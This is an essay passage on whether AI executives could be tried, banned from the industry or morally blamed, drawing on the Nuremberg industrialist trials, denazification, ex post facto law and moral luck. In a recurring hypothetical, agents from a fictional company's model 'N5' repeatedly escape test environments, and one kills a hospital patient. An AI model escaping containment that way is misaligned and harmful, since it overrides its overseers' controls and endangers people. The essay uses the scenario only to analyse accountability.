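Flick controlled one of Germany's largest coal and steel groups. Taylor's team charged him and five colleagues with using forced labour and plundering factories in occupied countries. Some of the men also faced charges of taking over Jewish-owned firms, and of financing or belonging to the SS, the Nazi organisation that ran the concentration camps. The judges convicted Flick of using forced labour, of plunder and of supporting the SS. He and his colleague Otto Steinbrinck had each helped to provide about 100,000 marks a year to a fund for the SS leader, Heinrich Himmler. The judges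 held that anyone who knowingly gave money to a criminal organisation was an accessory, however the organisation spent it. They dismissed the charge about Jewish-owned firms because the takeovers happened before the war.

The chemical company IG Farben built a synthetic rubber and fuel plant at Auschwitz and leased prisoners from the SS to work on it, many thousands of whom died. The judges acquitted all 23 executives on trial of preparing aggressive war. They convicted nine of plunder and five of using forced labour, including Fritz ter Meer, who was convicted of both. One judge, Paul Hebert, would have held the whole managing board responsible for the forced labour.

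At the Krupp trial, the judges dismissed the aggressive-war charge before the defence had presented its case. They convicted Alfried Krupp and ten colleagues of using forced labour, and also convicted six of the eleven of plunder. They sentenced Krupp to 12 years in prison and ordered him to forfeit all his property. In January 1951 John McCloy, the American high commissioner in Germany, reduced his sentence to the time he had served and returned the property, partly because no other defendant had been made to forfeit property.

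The historian Guillaume Mouralis told Justice Info that the sentences were light and the releases early because the Allies wanted German industry to rebuild West Germany as an ally in the Cold War. Most of the convicted executives recovered the positions they had lost in 1945. Ter Meer became chairman of Bayer's supervisory board in 1956, and Flick died in 1972 as one of the richest men in West Germany. A government that held "Berkeley trials" would have the same reason to be lenient if it needed AI companies for its defence or economy.

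### The suppliers of Zyklon B

A British military court in Hamburg had been much harsher in March 1946. Bruno Tesch owned a firm that supplied Zyklon B, a cyanide gas made to kill lice and other pests. The SS used it to murder people at Auschwitz. The prosecution had to prove that the gas had killed Allied nationals, that Tesch's firm had supplied it, and that the accused knew it would be used to kill people.

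Tesch said he thought the gas was used only for pest control, and much of it was. But a former bookkeeper testified to having read a travel report in which Tesch described advising the army to kill Jews with gas, and other staff remembered him talking about gassing people. The court convicted Tesch and his deputy, Karl Weinbacher, who ran the business while Tesch travelled, and the British hanged both. The court acquitted a technician, Joachim Drosihn, who had no influence over what the firm sold.

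At the IG Farben trial two years later, three executives faced a similar accusation over the same gas. They sat on the supervisory committee of Degesch, which controlled the distribution of Zyklon B and was 42.5 per cent owned by IG Farben. The judges acquitted them because the prosecution had not shown that they knew about the killings.

An AI company would be in Tesch's position if its managers learned that a customer was using N4 to plan a massacre and still renewed the customer's subscription. The accusation closest to Tesch's case is in *From Economy of Occupation to Economy of Genocide*, a 2025 report to the UN Human Rights Council by its special rapporteur Francesca Albanese. She alleges that Microsoft, Alphabet and Amazon gave Israel cloud and AI services that its military used in Gaza, and she cites the industrialists' trials as a precedent for holding executives liable. Israel denies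 committing genocide. Elmore alleges that Anthropic was involved in an attack in Iran on 28 February 2026 that killed 156 people, but she offers no evidence of what anyone at the company knew.

Charges of that kind would rest on existing war crimes law and concern one use of a model. Their success would not depend on how great a risk of extinction frontier AI posed.

### Breaking up IG Farben without a verdict

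The Allies acted against IG Farben as a company before its executives were tried. American forces took over its plants in their zone in July 1945, and on 30 November the four powers enacted Control Council Law No. 9, which seized all its property in Germany. The law's stated purpose was to stop Germany from threatening its neighbours again. It declared that the company had "knowingly and prominently" built up German war potential, although no court had made such a finding. In 1948 a court acquitted all the executives on trial of preparing aggressive war, but the break-up went ahead because it had never depended on their guilt.

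By the early 1950s the main works belonged to successor companies, the largest of which were BASF, Bayer and Hoechst. The old shareholders received shares in them. The break-up made power less concentrated in one firm, but most of the factories and much of the expertise stayed in use. A government that split Northfield into three companies would probably end up with three firms able to train models instead of one.

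A remnant of IG Farben survived to settle its debts. Norbert Wollheim, a former forced labourer at the company's Auschwitz plant, sued it, and in 1957 it agreed to pay 30 million marks to former prisoners. Much wider compensation followed lawsuits in American courts in the 1990s. In 2000 German companies and the government set up a foundation that had paid victims nearly 5 billion euros by 2007, according to Justice Info. If the Allies had wound IG Farben up completely in 1945, Wollheim would have had no company to sue, which is a practical reason to set aside funds when dissolving a company that has hurt people.

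American law would make Law No. 9 hard to copy. The Allies were legislating for an occupied country. If Congress seized a named company after declaring it guilty, the company could challenge the law as a bill of attainder and demand compensation for its property.

### Necessity and the pressure of competition

The industrialists argued that the Nazi state had left them no choice. It set their production quotas and assigned them forced labourers, and a manager who refused risked prison or worse. The judges in the Flick case accepted that the defendants had faced a "clear and present danger" and acquitted four of the six of using forced labour.

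The judges rejected the defence of necessity for Flick and his nephew Bernhard Weiss because the state had not forced them to act as they did. With Flick's knowledge and approval, Weiss had sought a larger share of the state's orders for freight cars than the firm was required to take, along with Soviet prisoners of war to do the work. The IG Farben judges used similar reasoning on forced labour, convicting only the executives who had taken the initiative in obtaining it.

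The Krupp defendants' claim that they had acted under threat failed completely. The judges found that the threats had not caused the firm to use forced labourers, because it had wanted them and gone looking for them. The defendants' will had "coincided with the will" of the officials who were supposedly compelling them. Krupp might have lost control of his plant and his managers their posts, but the judges held that this could not justify putting their own interests above those of "unfortunate victims who had no choice at all in the matter". The evidence against Krupp was more damning than in the Flick case, but different judges heard the two cases, and no appeals court existed to reconcile their rulings.

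A plea of competitive pressure is weaker than the one that succeeded in Flick. Nobody threatens to jail Northfield's chief executive for cancelling N6. The company would probably lose customers to rivals, or the board would replace the chief executive. Yudkowsky accepts in *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction* that Google would replace Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind, if he tried to shut it down. He may well be right, but the Krupp judges refused to treat the loss of a plant or a post as an excuse for harming people.

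Executives also help set the pace they complain about. The AI researcher Yoshua Bengio told the UN Security Council in September 2026 that the race is "the product of choices", some of them made by the companies, according to Yeni Şafak's *OpenAI, Anthropic chiefs warn UN against unilateral AI control*. At the same meeting, Amodei pledged that Anthropic would "slow down as much as necessary" to make each new system safe. If he were on trial, that pledge would make it hard for him to claim that competition had made slowing down impossible.

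Executives have a better argument than duress, which is that the world is safer if a careful company develops the technology first. The Krupp judges' comparison does not answer this argument, because the executive claims to be protecting the potential victims. But a jury would want evidence that Northfield was more careful than its competitors and that its presence had not made them go faster. Wynd Kaufmyn also claimed to be preventing a greater harm, and she lost even though she had done much less damage.

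The chief executive's legal position would be different if the government used the Defense Production Act to make Northfield finish N6 for the military, with criminal penalties for refusing. A chief executive who had objected and then obeyed would resemble the defendants acquitted in Flick, while one who had lobbied for the order would resemble Weiss, who was convicted.

### Punishing what was not yet a crime

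The Nuremberg defendants relied on the maxim *nullum crimen sine lege*, no crime without a law. People cannot obey a rule that does not exist yet, and a government that can make acts criminal after the fact can imprison anyone it likes. The objection was strongest against the charge of crimes against peace. Germany and other states had renounced war as a tool of policy in the Kellogg-Briand Pact of 1928, but the pact did not provide for punishing anyone who started a war.

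The International Military Tribunal first answered that the maxim against retroactive punishment was a principle of justice and did not limit a sovereign's power. Its second answer was that men who invaded their neighbours in breach of treaties must have known they were doing wrong, so it would be more unjust to let them go than to punish them. The first answer would let any victor do as it pleased. The second is better, but someone can know he is breaking a treaty without knowing that he personally could hang for it.

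War crimes raised far less difficulty because the Hague Regulations of 1907 already prohibited plunder and protected civilians under occupation, and murder was a crime in Germany throughout the Nazi period. Crimes against humanity fell in between. Britain, France and Russia used a similar phrase in 1915 to describe the massacres of Armenians, but no treaty defined the offence until the London Charter.

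Elmore is therefore right that the plea did not save the Nazi leaders, but the industrialists are a poor precedent for punishing a new crime. They went to prison mainly for plunder and forced labour, which the laws of war already restricted. The American tribunals convicted no industrialist of aggressive war, the newest charge.

Gustav Radbruch, a German legal philosopher and former justice minister, offered a more careful way around the maxim in 1946. He argued that judges should normally apply even an unjust statute, because people need to be able to rely on the law. But in his view, an intolerably unjust statute must give way to justice, and one that deliberately denies people's equality is not law at all. German courts used this formula in the 1990s to convict East Germans over the shooting of people who tried to cross the border, although East German law had appeared to allow the shootings.

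The Oxford philosopher H. L. A. Hart and Lon Fuller of Harvard debated a related case in 1958. In 1944 a German woman who wanted to be rid of her husband, a soldier, reported him for insulting Hitler. A military court sentenced him to death, but the army sent him to the front instead. After the war the woman said she had only used the law of the time, but a court convicted her of unlawfully depriving him of his liberty.

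Hart thought the statute was wicked but was still law. If the state wanted to punish her, he preferred that it pass an openly retroactive statute, because it would then at least be admitting that it was sacrificing one moral principle to another. Fuller thought that Nazi rule, with its secret decrees and its courts that ignored their own statutes, had lost much of what makes a system of rules law. He too preferred a retroactive statute, to mark a clean break with the past.

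None of this helps much against an AI executive. Radbruch's formula removes the permission an evil law gave for an act, such as killing, that was otherwise a crime. Northfield relies instead on the absence of any law against training N6, and striking down a statute cannot create one. Fuller's argument depends on the legal system having broken down, but Congress is openly debating whether to prohibit this work and has not done so.

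The American Constitution forbids Hart's solution, an openly retroactive statute. Article I bars both Congress and the states from passing *ex post facto* laws. In *Calder v. Bull* (1798) a Supreme Court justice explained that the ban covers laws that make an innocent act criminal after the fact or increase the punishment for a crime already committed. Prosecutors can't get round the ban by persuading a judge to stretch an old offence, because *Bouie v. City of Columbia* (1964) held that due process forbids an unforeseeable expansion of a criminal statute. Nor could a treaty authorise such a prosecution, since the Court confirmed in *Reid v. Covert* (1957) that treaties cannot override constitutional rights.

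International law leaves slightly more room for prosecution. The International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, a UN treaty that the United States has ratified, permits punishment for acts that were already criminal under "general principles of law recognized by the community of nations". But many nations subsidise the training of frontier AI models, so a prosecutor would struggle to show that nations regard it as criminal.

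The constitutional ban covers only retroactive criminal laws, so prosecutors could still bring charges over a fatal disaster under the homicide laws in force when it happened. Congress could also make AI training a crime from next March, and anyone who carried on in April could be imprisoned, even if they had started years earlier. Yudkowsky's reason for wanting a ban fits this kind of law much better than it fits Elmore's trials. In *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction* he says that a state's force should be "predictable, predicted, avoidable, and avoided". Executives could avoid punishment under a new ban by stopping, but not under a law that punished work they had already done.

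### How much of the comparison holds

The trials took place after millions of people had been killed, and prosecutors could connect particular prisoners with particular factories. So far, frontier AI has led to break-ins and allegedly contributed to individual deaths. The disaster in Elmore's scenario would change that, but a court would then be trying the people behind it. A company whose models had played no part in the disaster could not be guilty of causing it, however recklessly the company had behaved.

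The evidence of knowledge also differs, because Krupp's managers knew that there were prisoners in their factories, while people at AI companies have warned of harm that might happen. In September 2026 Evan Hubinger of Anthropic wrote that "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans", and added that the company did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence, as Fortune (2026) reports. His statement, like the chief executives' warnings, could help to prove recklessness. But the Nuremberg judges punished industrialists for harm that had happened, and they acquitted Schacht although he knew better than almost anyone how heavily Germany was arming.

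No international court could now try executives for building frontier models. *Enforcing an AI Moratorium* (Opinio Juris, 2025) points out that the International Criminal Court tries individuals, not companies, and only for genocide, crimes against humanity, war crimes and aggression. The paper suggests the court as a possible model for holding individuals to a future limit on computing power. But even if member states added an AI crime, the court's statute would stop it from punishing conduct from before the change.

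The largest difference is that Germany had lost a war. The Allies governed the country, held the suspects and had the companies' files, and no German government could object. Elmore's warning shot would anger the public, but it would not put the United States under occupation. The country would have to prosecute its own citizens in its own courts, where they could rely on the Constitution. Some defendants would be running companies that supply the government. The government would also have to explain why officials who had known of the danger and bought the product were not on trial too.

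The principle that people are responsible for what they do inside a company does carry over. The judges did not excuse Flick or Krupp because they had acted through a firm or because subordinates had handled the prisoners. They also did not convict people for their titles alone, and they acquitted members of the Degesch committee. They asked what each man had known, what he could have stopped and whether he had taken the initiative. A court could ask the same questions if an escape of N5 killed somebody, provided the conduct was already a crime when it took place. Drosihn's defence would be open to an engineer who had no say in the test, but not to a director who had read the warnings and ordered it.

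## Denazification and the exclusion of a whole profession

The courts at Nuremberg tried about 200 people, but roughly eight million Germans had belonged to the Nazi Party. The Allies dealt with the rest mainly through denazification, which decided who could keep an influential job. *Die Entnazifizierung* (2011), a paper from the German parliament's research service, distinguishes denazification from internment, which locked up people the occupiers thought dangerous, and from prosecution, which punished crimes. The main penalty in denazification was dismissal. An AI equivalent would force people out of the industry without convicting them of a crime.

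### Questionnaires and tribunals in the American zone

At first American officers decided who could hold important posts. A German who held or wanted one filled in a long questionnaire, the *Fragebogen*, and investigators checked the answers against Nazi Party records. Rules issued in July 1945 barred anyone who had joined the party before May 1937. In September the military government extended the purge to all of business, where active Nazis could now do only ordinary labour. By the end of May 1946 it had made 1.5 million findings, according to OMGUS's *Denazification (Cumulative Review)* (1948), the military government's account of its own work. About 247,000 of them made removal or exclusion compulsory.

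In March 1946 the German states in the zone passed the Law for Liberation from National Socialism and Militarism, which handed the work to German tribunals. The law (*Gesetz zur Befreiung von Nationalsozialismus und Militarismus*, Bayerisches Gesetz- und Verordnungsblatt, 1946) required every German over 18 to register and describe their past. Each tribunal had a chairman and at least two lay members, all known opponents of Nazism. One of them came, where possible, from the same line of work as the person under review, but could not be a business competitor.

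The tribunals sorted people into five groups. The numbers run to September 1950 and come from *The Present Status of Denazification*, which McCloy (1950) wrote while he was high commissioner.

| Group | Who belonged in it | Main penalties | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Major offenders | Leading Nazis, and people who committed political crimes or gave the regime major support | 2 to 10 years in a labour camp, loss of nearly all property, work ban of at least 10 years | 1,698 |
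| Offenders | Activists, militarists and profiteers | Up to 5 years in a labour camp, loss of some or all property, work ban of at least 5 years | 22,598 |
| Lesser offenders | Mostly offenders with mitigating circumstances | Probation, usually 2 to 3 years, without running any but a small business | 106,995 |
| Followers | Nominal members and insignificant supporters | Payments to a reparations fund | 487,996 |
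| Exonerated | Members who had actively resisted and suffered for it | None | 18,571 |

Under the work bans, people in the top two groups could not practise a profession, own or supervise a business, teach, preach, work as journalists or hold any job above ordinary labour. They also lost their publicly funded pensions, the right to vote and the right to keep a car.

The law reversed the usual burden of proof. An appendix listed Nazi offices and organisations, and anyone who had held a listed office or belonged to a listed organisation counted as an offender or major offender until they showed "in a clear and convincing manner" that they belonged in a milder group. Party membership alone was not supposed to decide a person's group. But anyone chargeable under the law lost any job above ordinary labour until a tribunal cleared them, and for many people this loss of work while they waited was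 the worst penalty.

About 13.4 million people registered, and nearly 3.7 million of them were chargeable. Prosecutors amnestied or dropped 2.7 million of those cases. The tribunals decided fewer than a million and amnestied a third of the people who came before them. They fined about 573,000 people and restricted the employment of 125,510, less than 1 per cent of those registered.

### Why it faltered

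In March 1947 the military government calculated that the tribunals would need another eight and a half years to clear their cases. The rules required the tribunals to try the serious cases first, but they gave in to local pressure and heard minor ones first. Minor party members pressed for early hearings because they wanted their jobs back, while serious offenders expected heavy penalties and kept quiet. McCloy admits that by the time many of the serious cases came up, Germans were too tired of denazification to care much about the result.

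Because the accused had to prove their innocence, they collected testimonials from priests, colleagues and neighbours. Germans called these letters *Persilscheine*, after a washing powder, and acquaintances often wrote them for one another. According to McCloy, a rich employer who had given the party large sums could get a lighter penalty than a cobbler who had denounced people on his street, because the neighbours who judged the employer had no complaint if he had treated his workers kindly.

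By March 1947 prosecutors had charged about 59,000 people as offenders. The tribunals kept roughly 4,300 of them in that group or a worse one and downgraded half of the 59,000 to followers. Some of these reductions were proper corrections, since prosecutors had to charge people according to the list whatever the evidence. But penalties also shrank on appeal. Bierl (2008), in *Zur Entnazifizierung im Landkreis Fürstenfeldbruck*, found that verdicts in one Bavarian district grew milder at each stage. The first tribunal ordered a Nazi district leader, Franz Emmer, to forfeit everything he owned, but he ended up paying 500 marks.

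The country also needed skilled people. The Bavarian town of Wasserburg am Inn lost 20 doctors to the purge, probably all it had. The British exempted or favoured whole professions in their zone and put efficient administration first when it conflicted with denazification, according to the Wissenschaftliche Dienste des Deutschen Bundestages. But some people who seemed indispensable turned out not to be. OMGUS, the American military government, reports that the Americans removed a third of the people they screened in German finance without disrupting its essential work, although OMGUS had an interest in saying so.

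The Americans narrowed the programme by amnesty. In August 1946 they exempted people born after 1 January 1919, and that December they exempted people who were poor or badly disabled, except those charged as offenders or worse. From October 1947 most followers could return to work before their hearings. The Cold War gave Washington another reason to finish quickly. In 1951 West Germany gave most dismissed officials a legal route back into public service, except those in the top two groups. Historians later commissioned by the justice ministry found that 77 per cent of its senior officials in 1957 had been Nazi Party members.

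The western zones are hard to compare because their authorities counted differently. German History in Documents and Images' *Analysis of Denazification Categories in the Western Occupation Zones* puts the share found seriously guilty at 2.5 per cent in the American zone and 0.1 per cent in the French. The purge of important posts was broader in the Soviet zone, but it also helped the Communists take control, and former Nazis could rehabilitate themselves by supporting them.

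Historians disagree about what the programme achieved. In his 1972 study of Bavaria, Lutz Niethammer called the tribunals a "follower factory" because they restored the respectability of people the Americans had dismissed. The military government's figures support him. It had barred about 43,000 people in the tribunals' early caseload from their posts, and by March 1947 the tribunals had classified nearly 27,000 of them as followers. Mikkel Dack takes a more favourable view in *Everyday Denazification in Postwar Germany* (2023), arguing that the questionnaire made millions of people distance themselves from Nazism when they described their own lives. The philosopher Hermann Lübbe argued in 1983 that a tactful silence about the past had helped former Nazis become citizens of a democracy.

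Niethammer judges the programme by whether it removed people from power, and his case on that point is very strong. The programme's effect on what Germans believed is much harder to measure, because losing the war and soon growing richer could also have changed their beliefs.

### The same idea in Iraq

On 16 May 2003 Paul Bremer, the American administrator of occupied Iraq, permanently banned the top four ranks of Saddam Hussein's Baath Party from public employment. He also ordered the dismissal of any full party member in the top three layers of management at a ministry, university or hospital. Bremer expected to remove about 20,000 people. Estimates of how many lost their jobs vary widely, up to about 100,000. Those dismissed included thousands of schoolteachers, many of whom had joined the party to get or keep a post.

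The order resembled the American rules of 1945 more than the law of 1946, because it judged people by rank and gave nobody a hearing before dismissal, although Bremer could grant exceptions. He then passed the programme to a commission under Ahmed Chalabi, which could exclude some of Chalabi's political rivals. In April 2004 Bremer admitted that Iraqis had applied the policy badly and promised faster appeals. A successor body was still using the rules in 2010, when it barred about 500 candidates from a parliamentary election.

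Iraq's ministries lost experienced managers when the country most needed them, and some of those excluded joined the insurgency. It's hard to say how much of the violence the de-Baathification order caused, because a week later Bremer also dissolved the army, which put several hundred thousand men with military training out of work. Germany's programme was gentler in practice, largely because most of the people it was meant to exclude were not excluded.

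### What each kind of judge can decide

The philosopher Karl Jaspers lectured on German guilt at Heidelberg in the winter of 1945–46. The Nazis had forced him out of his professorship in 1937, and his wife was Jewish. In *The Question of German Guilt* (1946) he separated four kinds of guilt that he thought people were confusing:

- Criminal guilt comes from breaking a definite law. A court decides it and imposes punishment.
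- Political guilt falls on all the citizens of a state for what the state has done. After a war the victor decides what they owe, such as reparations.
- Moral guilt concerns what a person did, even under orders. Only that person's conscience, helped by friends who care about them, can judge it.
- Metaphysical guilt comes from failing in solidarity with other human beings, as when someone stays alive while others are murdered. Jaspers left it to God.

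He denied that a whole people could be criminally or morally guilty. They could owe reparations together without all being culprits.

The Law for Liberation mixed these kinds of guilt together. It made "avowed believers" in Nazism liable to be sent to a labour camp, so tribunals had to judge people's convictions and punish them as a court would. A party member could be exonerated only if he had resisted and suffered for it. Someone who had merely kept quiet was classed as a follower and fined for a failure that Jaspers would mostly have left to conscience. The *Persilscheine* were a natural result, because people who expect a tribunal to examine their conscience will say whatever it wants to hear.

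Jaspers gave employers no part in this. An employer, or an agency that licenses people for dangerous work, decides whether to trust someone with a job, and can refuse without finding them guilty of anything. Suppose a Northfield manager ignored two escapes by N5, and a third escape killed a hospital patient. Even if a court acquitted the manager, an employer could reasonably decide never to let them run another test.

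An engineer who believed that N6 might kill everyone, but stayed for the salary, must answer to their own conscience. An employer could not reliably find out what the engineer believed at the time, and asking would mostly identify people who are good at expressing regret. If the government had known of the danger and allowed the work, taxpayers might owe the victims compensation without each being responsible for the escape. This is political guilt in Jaspers's sense.

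### Who an AI ban might cover

Nobody seems to have published a proposal for an AI version of denazification. Elmore's post predicts trials, not work bans. The closest proposal is the Sanders bill's ten-year ban from the industry, but it would apply only to people who broke the new law.

American courts would probably stop a ban based only on lawful past work. After the Civil War, Missouri barred people from several professions unless they swore they had never supported the Confederacy. John Cummings, a Catholic priest, preached without taking the oath. In *Cummings v. Missouri* (1867), the Supreme Court held that taking away a person's profession for past conduct can be punishment, and struck the rule down as a bill of attainder and a retroactive law. But in *Hawker v. New York* (1898), the Court let New York stop a doctor from practising because of a crime he had committed before the ban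 existed, since a criminal record bore on his fitness to treat patients. A ban therefore needs a proven fault that is relevant to the job.

Bans on individual directors fit that rule best. British courts can already disqualify an unfit director for up to 15 years. In 2018 Elizabeth Holmes, the founder of the blood-testing company Theranos, settled a fraud case by accepting a ten-year ban on running a public company. A judge could likewise ban an AI executive who had lied about an escape, after giving the executive a chance to answer the evidence. A banned director might still run the company through friends or start another one abroad. The Law for Liberation partly dealt with the first problem by placing a lesser offender's business under a trustee, and a modern court could do the same with a founder's voting shares. Bans on individuals would remove almost nobody from safety research. But,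 like a prison sentence, a ban would not by itself stop N6.

A ban on senior researchers would do more to slow development, because few people know how to train a frontier model. It would also be less fair, because a researcher can be senior without having ignored a warning, and the group includes safety researchers such as Anthropic's Evan Hubinger. Foreign governments would want to hire anyone it excluded, just as the United States brought over hundreds of German scientists and engineers after the war, partly to keep them from the Soviet Union. They included Wernher von Braun, a former SS officer who later directed work on NASA's Moon rocket. The US government could make such moves harder. In October 2022 it required Americans to get a licence before helping to make advanced chips in China, even if they worked there, but that rule does not bind foreign researchers who go home.

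Excluding everyone who had trained frontier models would repeat serious mistakes from the denazification of 1945. The government would first have to decide who counted, from the engineers who wrote the training code to the contractors who graded a model's answers. If it presumed guilt and let people apply for clearance, applications from junior staff would create a backlog while executives' lawyers held back their clients' cases. The ban would also exclude many of the employees who have called for a slowdown or endorsed the Sanders bill. An engineer who expected to lose their career anyway would have less reason to resign in protest or report a model's escape.

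A blanket ban on the profession would also cause the greatest loss to safety work. A treaty like MIRI's would need inspectors who can tell a training run from ordinary use, and most people with that skill learned it at the companies the treaty would stop. A general halt would already keep all of them from training frontier models, without any finding against them. Banning the people as well would only stop them from using their knowledge for other work, including inspection.

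Nuclear regulation offers a narrower model. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission can bar a person from licensed work, usually for a few years, for deliberate misconduct such as falsifying safety records, and the person can demand a hearing. If Congress created a licence for frontier training, it could give the AI regulator the same power. A Northfield manager who had hidden an escape could then lose the right to run tests, while the engineers who reported it kept theirs.

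## Who deserves blame for imposing a risk

A regulator can bar a Northfield manager from running tests without deciding what the manager deserves, but a court must decide that before sending the manager to prison. If the tests have hurt nobody so far, supporters of prosecution must explain why putting other people's lives at risk deserves punishment in itself.

### Two drunk drivers and two laboratories

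Two people drive home equally drunk, and both cars swerve onto the pavement. One car kills a pedestrian, while the other hits nobody. Most people blame the driver who killed someone far more, and a court may convict him of manslaughter. Yet the drivers differ only in whether somebody happened to be walking there. The philosopher Bernard Williams named this problem "moral luck" in 1976. Thomas Nagel's reply, *Moral Luck*, uses the example of a drunk driver to argue that our ideas about blame conflict. We think people are to blame only for what they control, but we also blame them for results they don't control. If we applied the first idea consistently, we could blame people for almost nothing, because they don't control their temperaments or the situations they face either.

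Suppose Northfield and a rival, Eastmoor, each learn that agents have twice escaped from a test environment. Both chief executives order another test without fixing the leak. Northfield's agent gets into a hospital's network and a patient dies. Eastmoor's agent gets into an unused server and does no damage.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Luck* (2004) describes an answer from the philosopher Michael Zimmerman, who distinguishes what people are to blame for from how much blame they deserve. On his view, Northfield's chief executive is to blame for a death and Eastmoor's is not, but they deserve equal blame. Williams's example helps to explain why the two cases still feel different. A lorry driver who runs over a child through no fault of his own feels a regret that no bystander feels, and may want to make amends. Northfield likewise owes the patient's family compensation,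 though its chief executive need not be a worse person than Eastmoor's.

Unequal prison sentences are harder to defend. The philosopher David Lewis, in *The Punishment That Leaves Something to Chance*, imagines that Dee and Dum each shoot at an enemy and only Dee hits. They are equally wicked and equally dangerous, and the law can't deter hits separately from shots, because nobody makes a separate choice about whether to succeed. The best defence Lewis could find for punishing Dee more is that the law runs a disguised lottery, in which everyone who shoots faces the same odds of the heavier sentence. He thought this defence was probably not good enough. The legal theorists Larry Alexander and Kimberly Ferzan argue that resulting harm should never affect punishment, according to Simons, in *Retributivism Refined—or Run Amok?*

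American law still gives results great weight when the offender was reckless. Johnson (2013) points out that the Model Penal Code makes reckless endangerment only a misdemeanour, whereas recklessly killing someone is manslaughter, a felony. One reason for leniency is that a reckless person isn't trying to hurt anybody. *Criminalizing Endangerment*, by Ferrante, explains how the philosopher Antony Duff builds on this difference by separating attacks from endangerments. Duff's distinction could justify punishing Eastmoor's chief executive less than Dum, but not less than Northfield's, who also hoped nothing would happen.

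The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that in experiments by Markus Kneer and Edouard Machery, people who compared two versions of a story that differed only in outcome tended to blame both characters equally. People who read only one version blamed the character more when the harm was worse, almost entirely because they thought the character had been more negligent. Northfield's jurors would see only the version in which the patient died, so they might think the test was more careless than it was. Safety rules written before the test would give them a better standard for judging it.

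Blame that depends on results can't be assigned for extinction, because anyone left to judge Northfield will live in a world where the gamble succeeded. Nagel thinks a good outcome can sometimes vindicate a risky choice, as it might for someone who starts a revolution. People would admire a chief executive whose superintelligence cured cancer. But Nagel also says that some acts are "so risky, that no results can make them all right".

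Lewis's argument shows persuasively that someone can deserve punishment before anyone is hurt, if they knew about the risk and had no adequate reason to take it. A drunk driver has no reason that a pedestrian could be expected to accept, but AI executives say they do have reasons.

### Four excuses

Executives often say that if they don't build a dangerous model, someone else will. In its best form, this excuse is about what would change if Northfield stopped. If Eastmoor would finish an equivalent of N6 six months later, closing Northfield would delay such a model by six months at most. The political theorist Dennis Thompson (2017), in *Designing Responsibility*, objects that Eastmoor could say the same about Northfield, and then nobody would be responsible for a danger the two companies had created together. He would treat an act as a cause if, with nobody else ready to do the same thing,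 the harm would not have happened without it.

Thompson also recommends describing precisely what people are responsible for. Somebody else might have built a model like N6, but only Northfield chose to test N5 in an environment it knew was leaking. The excuse therefore applies much better to the decision to compete than to careless work. If it is true, it also gives legislators a good reason to stop every company at once instead of prosecuting one.

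Another defence is that taking part lets a careful company make the technology safer. NDTV's *'AI Could Kill Us All By Decade-End'* quotes Jacob Coxon, a researcher who resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, as writing that his former colleagues believe "no one else will act responsibly, so they must do it themselves". This is a claim that the work is right, not just that the people doing it shouldn't be blamed, so if Northfield does lower the total risk, its executives deserve thanks.

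In 1973 Williams described George, an unemployed chemist with a family to support, who is offered a job in a weapons laboratory. If he refuses, a more zealous chemist will take it and work faster. If only results matter, George should accept, but Williams thought this view ignored the importance of a person's deepest commitments. A company's founders also have a weaker case than George, because he would fill an existing post, whereas they raised the money to create new posts and may have made their rivals go faster.

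Every laboratory can believe that it is the careful one, and if they all act on that belief, they will produce the race they feared. Coxon said he hadn't seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast its competitors, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), but he thought "excessive paranoia" about OpenAI and China sometimes helped justify pushing ahead. Mint's *Researcher Jacob Coxon who warned 'AI could kill us all'* quotes Anthropic's statement that it is taking steps to "prioritize safety over speed when the two are in tension". A company that claims to be making AI safer would be more convincing if it named the conditions under which it would stop and let outsiders decide whether they had been met. In February, Anthropic instead dropped its promise to pause even in a close race.

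Executives can also say that governments allowed the work. Elected governments decide how much pollution people must breathe and how fast cars may go, so a company could reasonably expect them to decide about AI too. This is a strong objection to imprisoning anyone for lawful work but a weaker answer to moral blame. Congress has not forbidden training N6, but no official has examined and approved it, and people in other countries had no say in electing Congress.

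Even explicit approval would relieve Northfield of blame only if the officials understood the danger and were free to refuse. Officials currently struggle to get information. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google agreed to send representatives to a New York City Council hearing on 5 October after the speaker's office warned that they could be subpoenaed. The Business Times' *Ex-Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon testifies at New York City Council AI hearing* also reports that SpaceX's AI unit did not comply with requests to appear. A company that keeps officials ignorant, or lobbies them not to act, can't use their inaction as an excuse.

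The companies' last excuse is that they warned everyone. A warning excuses somebody only if the people who hear it can get out of the way. Salon's *If AI kills us, don't blame the machine* (2026) compares developers to someone who finds a cable car stopped at the top of a steep hill and releases the brake without knowing where the track leads. Shouting first would help people who could jump clear, but nobody can escape a risk that AI imposes on everyone. Still, hiding the danger would have been much worse, and the companies' warnings have helped legislators take it seriously.

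Salon also suspects that the warnings flatter the companies and attract investment. Coxon denies that they are a marketing stunt, and says executives sound calmer in the press than they do in private. Neither account makes the excuse much stronger, because an executive who means the warning knows of the danger, and one who doesn't is misleading the public. Still, an executive who sincerely warns the public gives others a chance to stop the danger, and so deserves somewhat less blame than one who takes the same risk in secret.

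### How blame spreads through a company

In 1980 Thompson described the "problem of many hands", the difficulty of blaming individuals for what large organisations do. Blaming a few individuals may punish people who couldn't have prevented the harm, while blaming only the organisation ignores differences in what its members did. Thompson would ask whether each person contributed to the outcome and could have acted otherwise. Ignorance is no excuse if they chose not to know or should have found out.

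At Northfield, the chief executive who ordered the third test deserves the most blame for the patient's death. A chief executive who hadn't read about the escapes might still be at fault. On Thompson's view, executives can be at fault for a mistake they didn't foresee if they should have known that mistakes of that kind were likely, for instance because staff were under pressure to finish quickly. The directors' share of the blame depends on what they knew and whether they asked. An investor who pressed for an early release contributed more than a pension fund that only owned shares. Officials who knew of the leak and had the power to close the test environment are partly to blame too. An engineer who reported the leak and was overruled deserves little or no blame.

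Those shares of blame may seem small next to a disaster. Thompson accepts that an organisation can do more harm than its members together can fairly be blamed for. He would therefore also ask who designed the organisation badly or failed to fix it, and would make specific people responsible for watching for future defects. Northfield could give one officer the power to stop any test, so that if a leak then went unfixed, it would be clear who had to answer for it. The officer would need to be independent of the team racing to release N5, but would probably depend on that team for information. Thompson recognises this tension and does not claim to resolve it.

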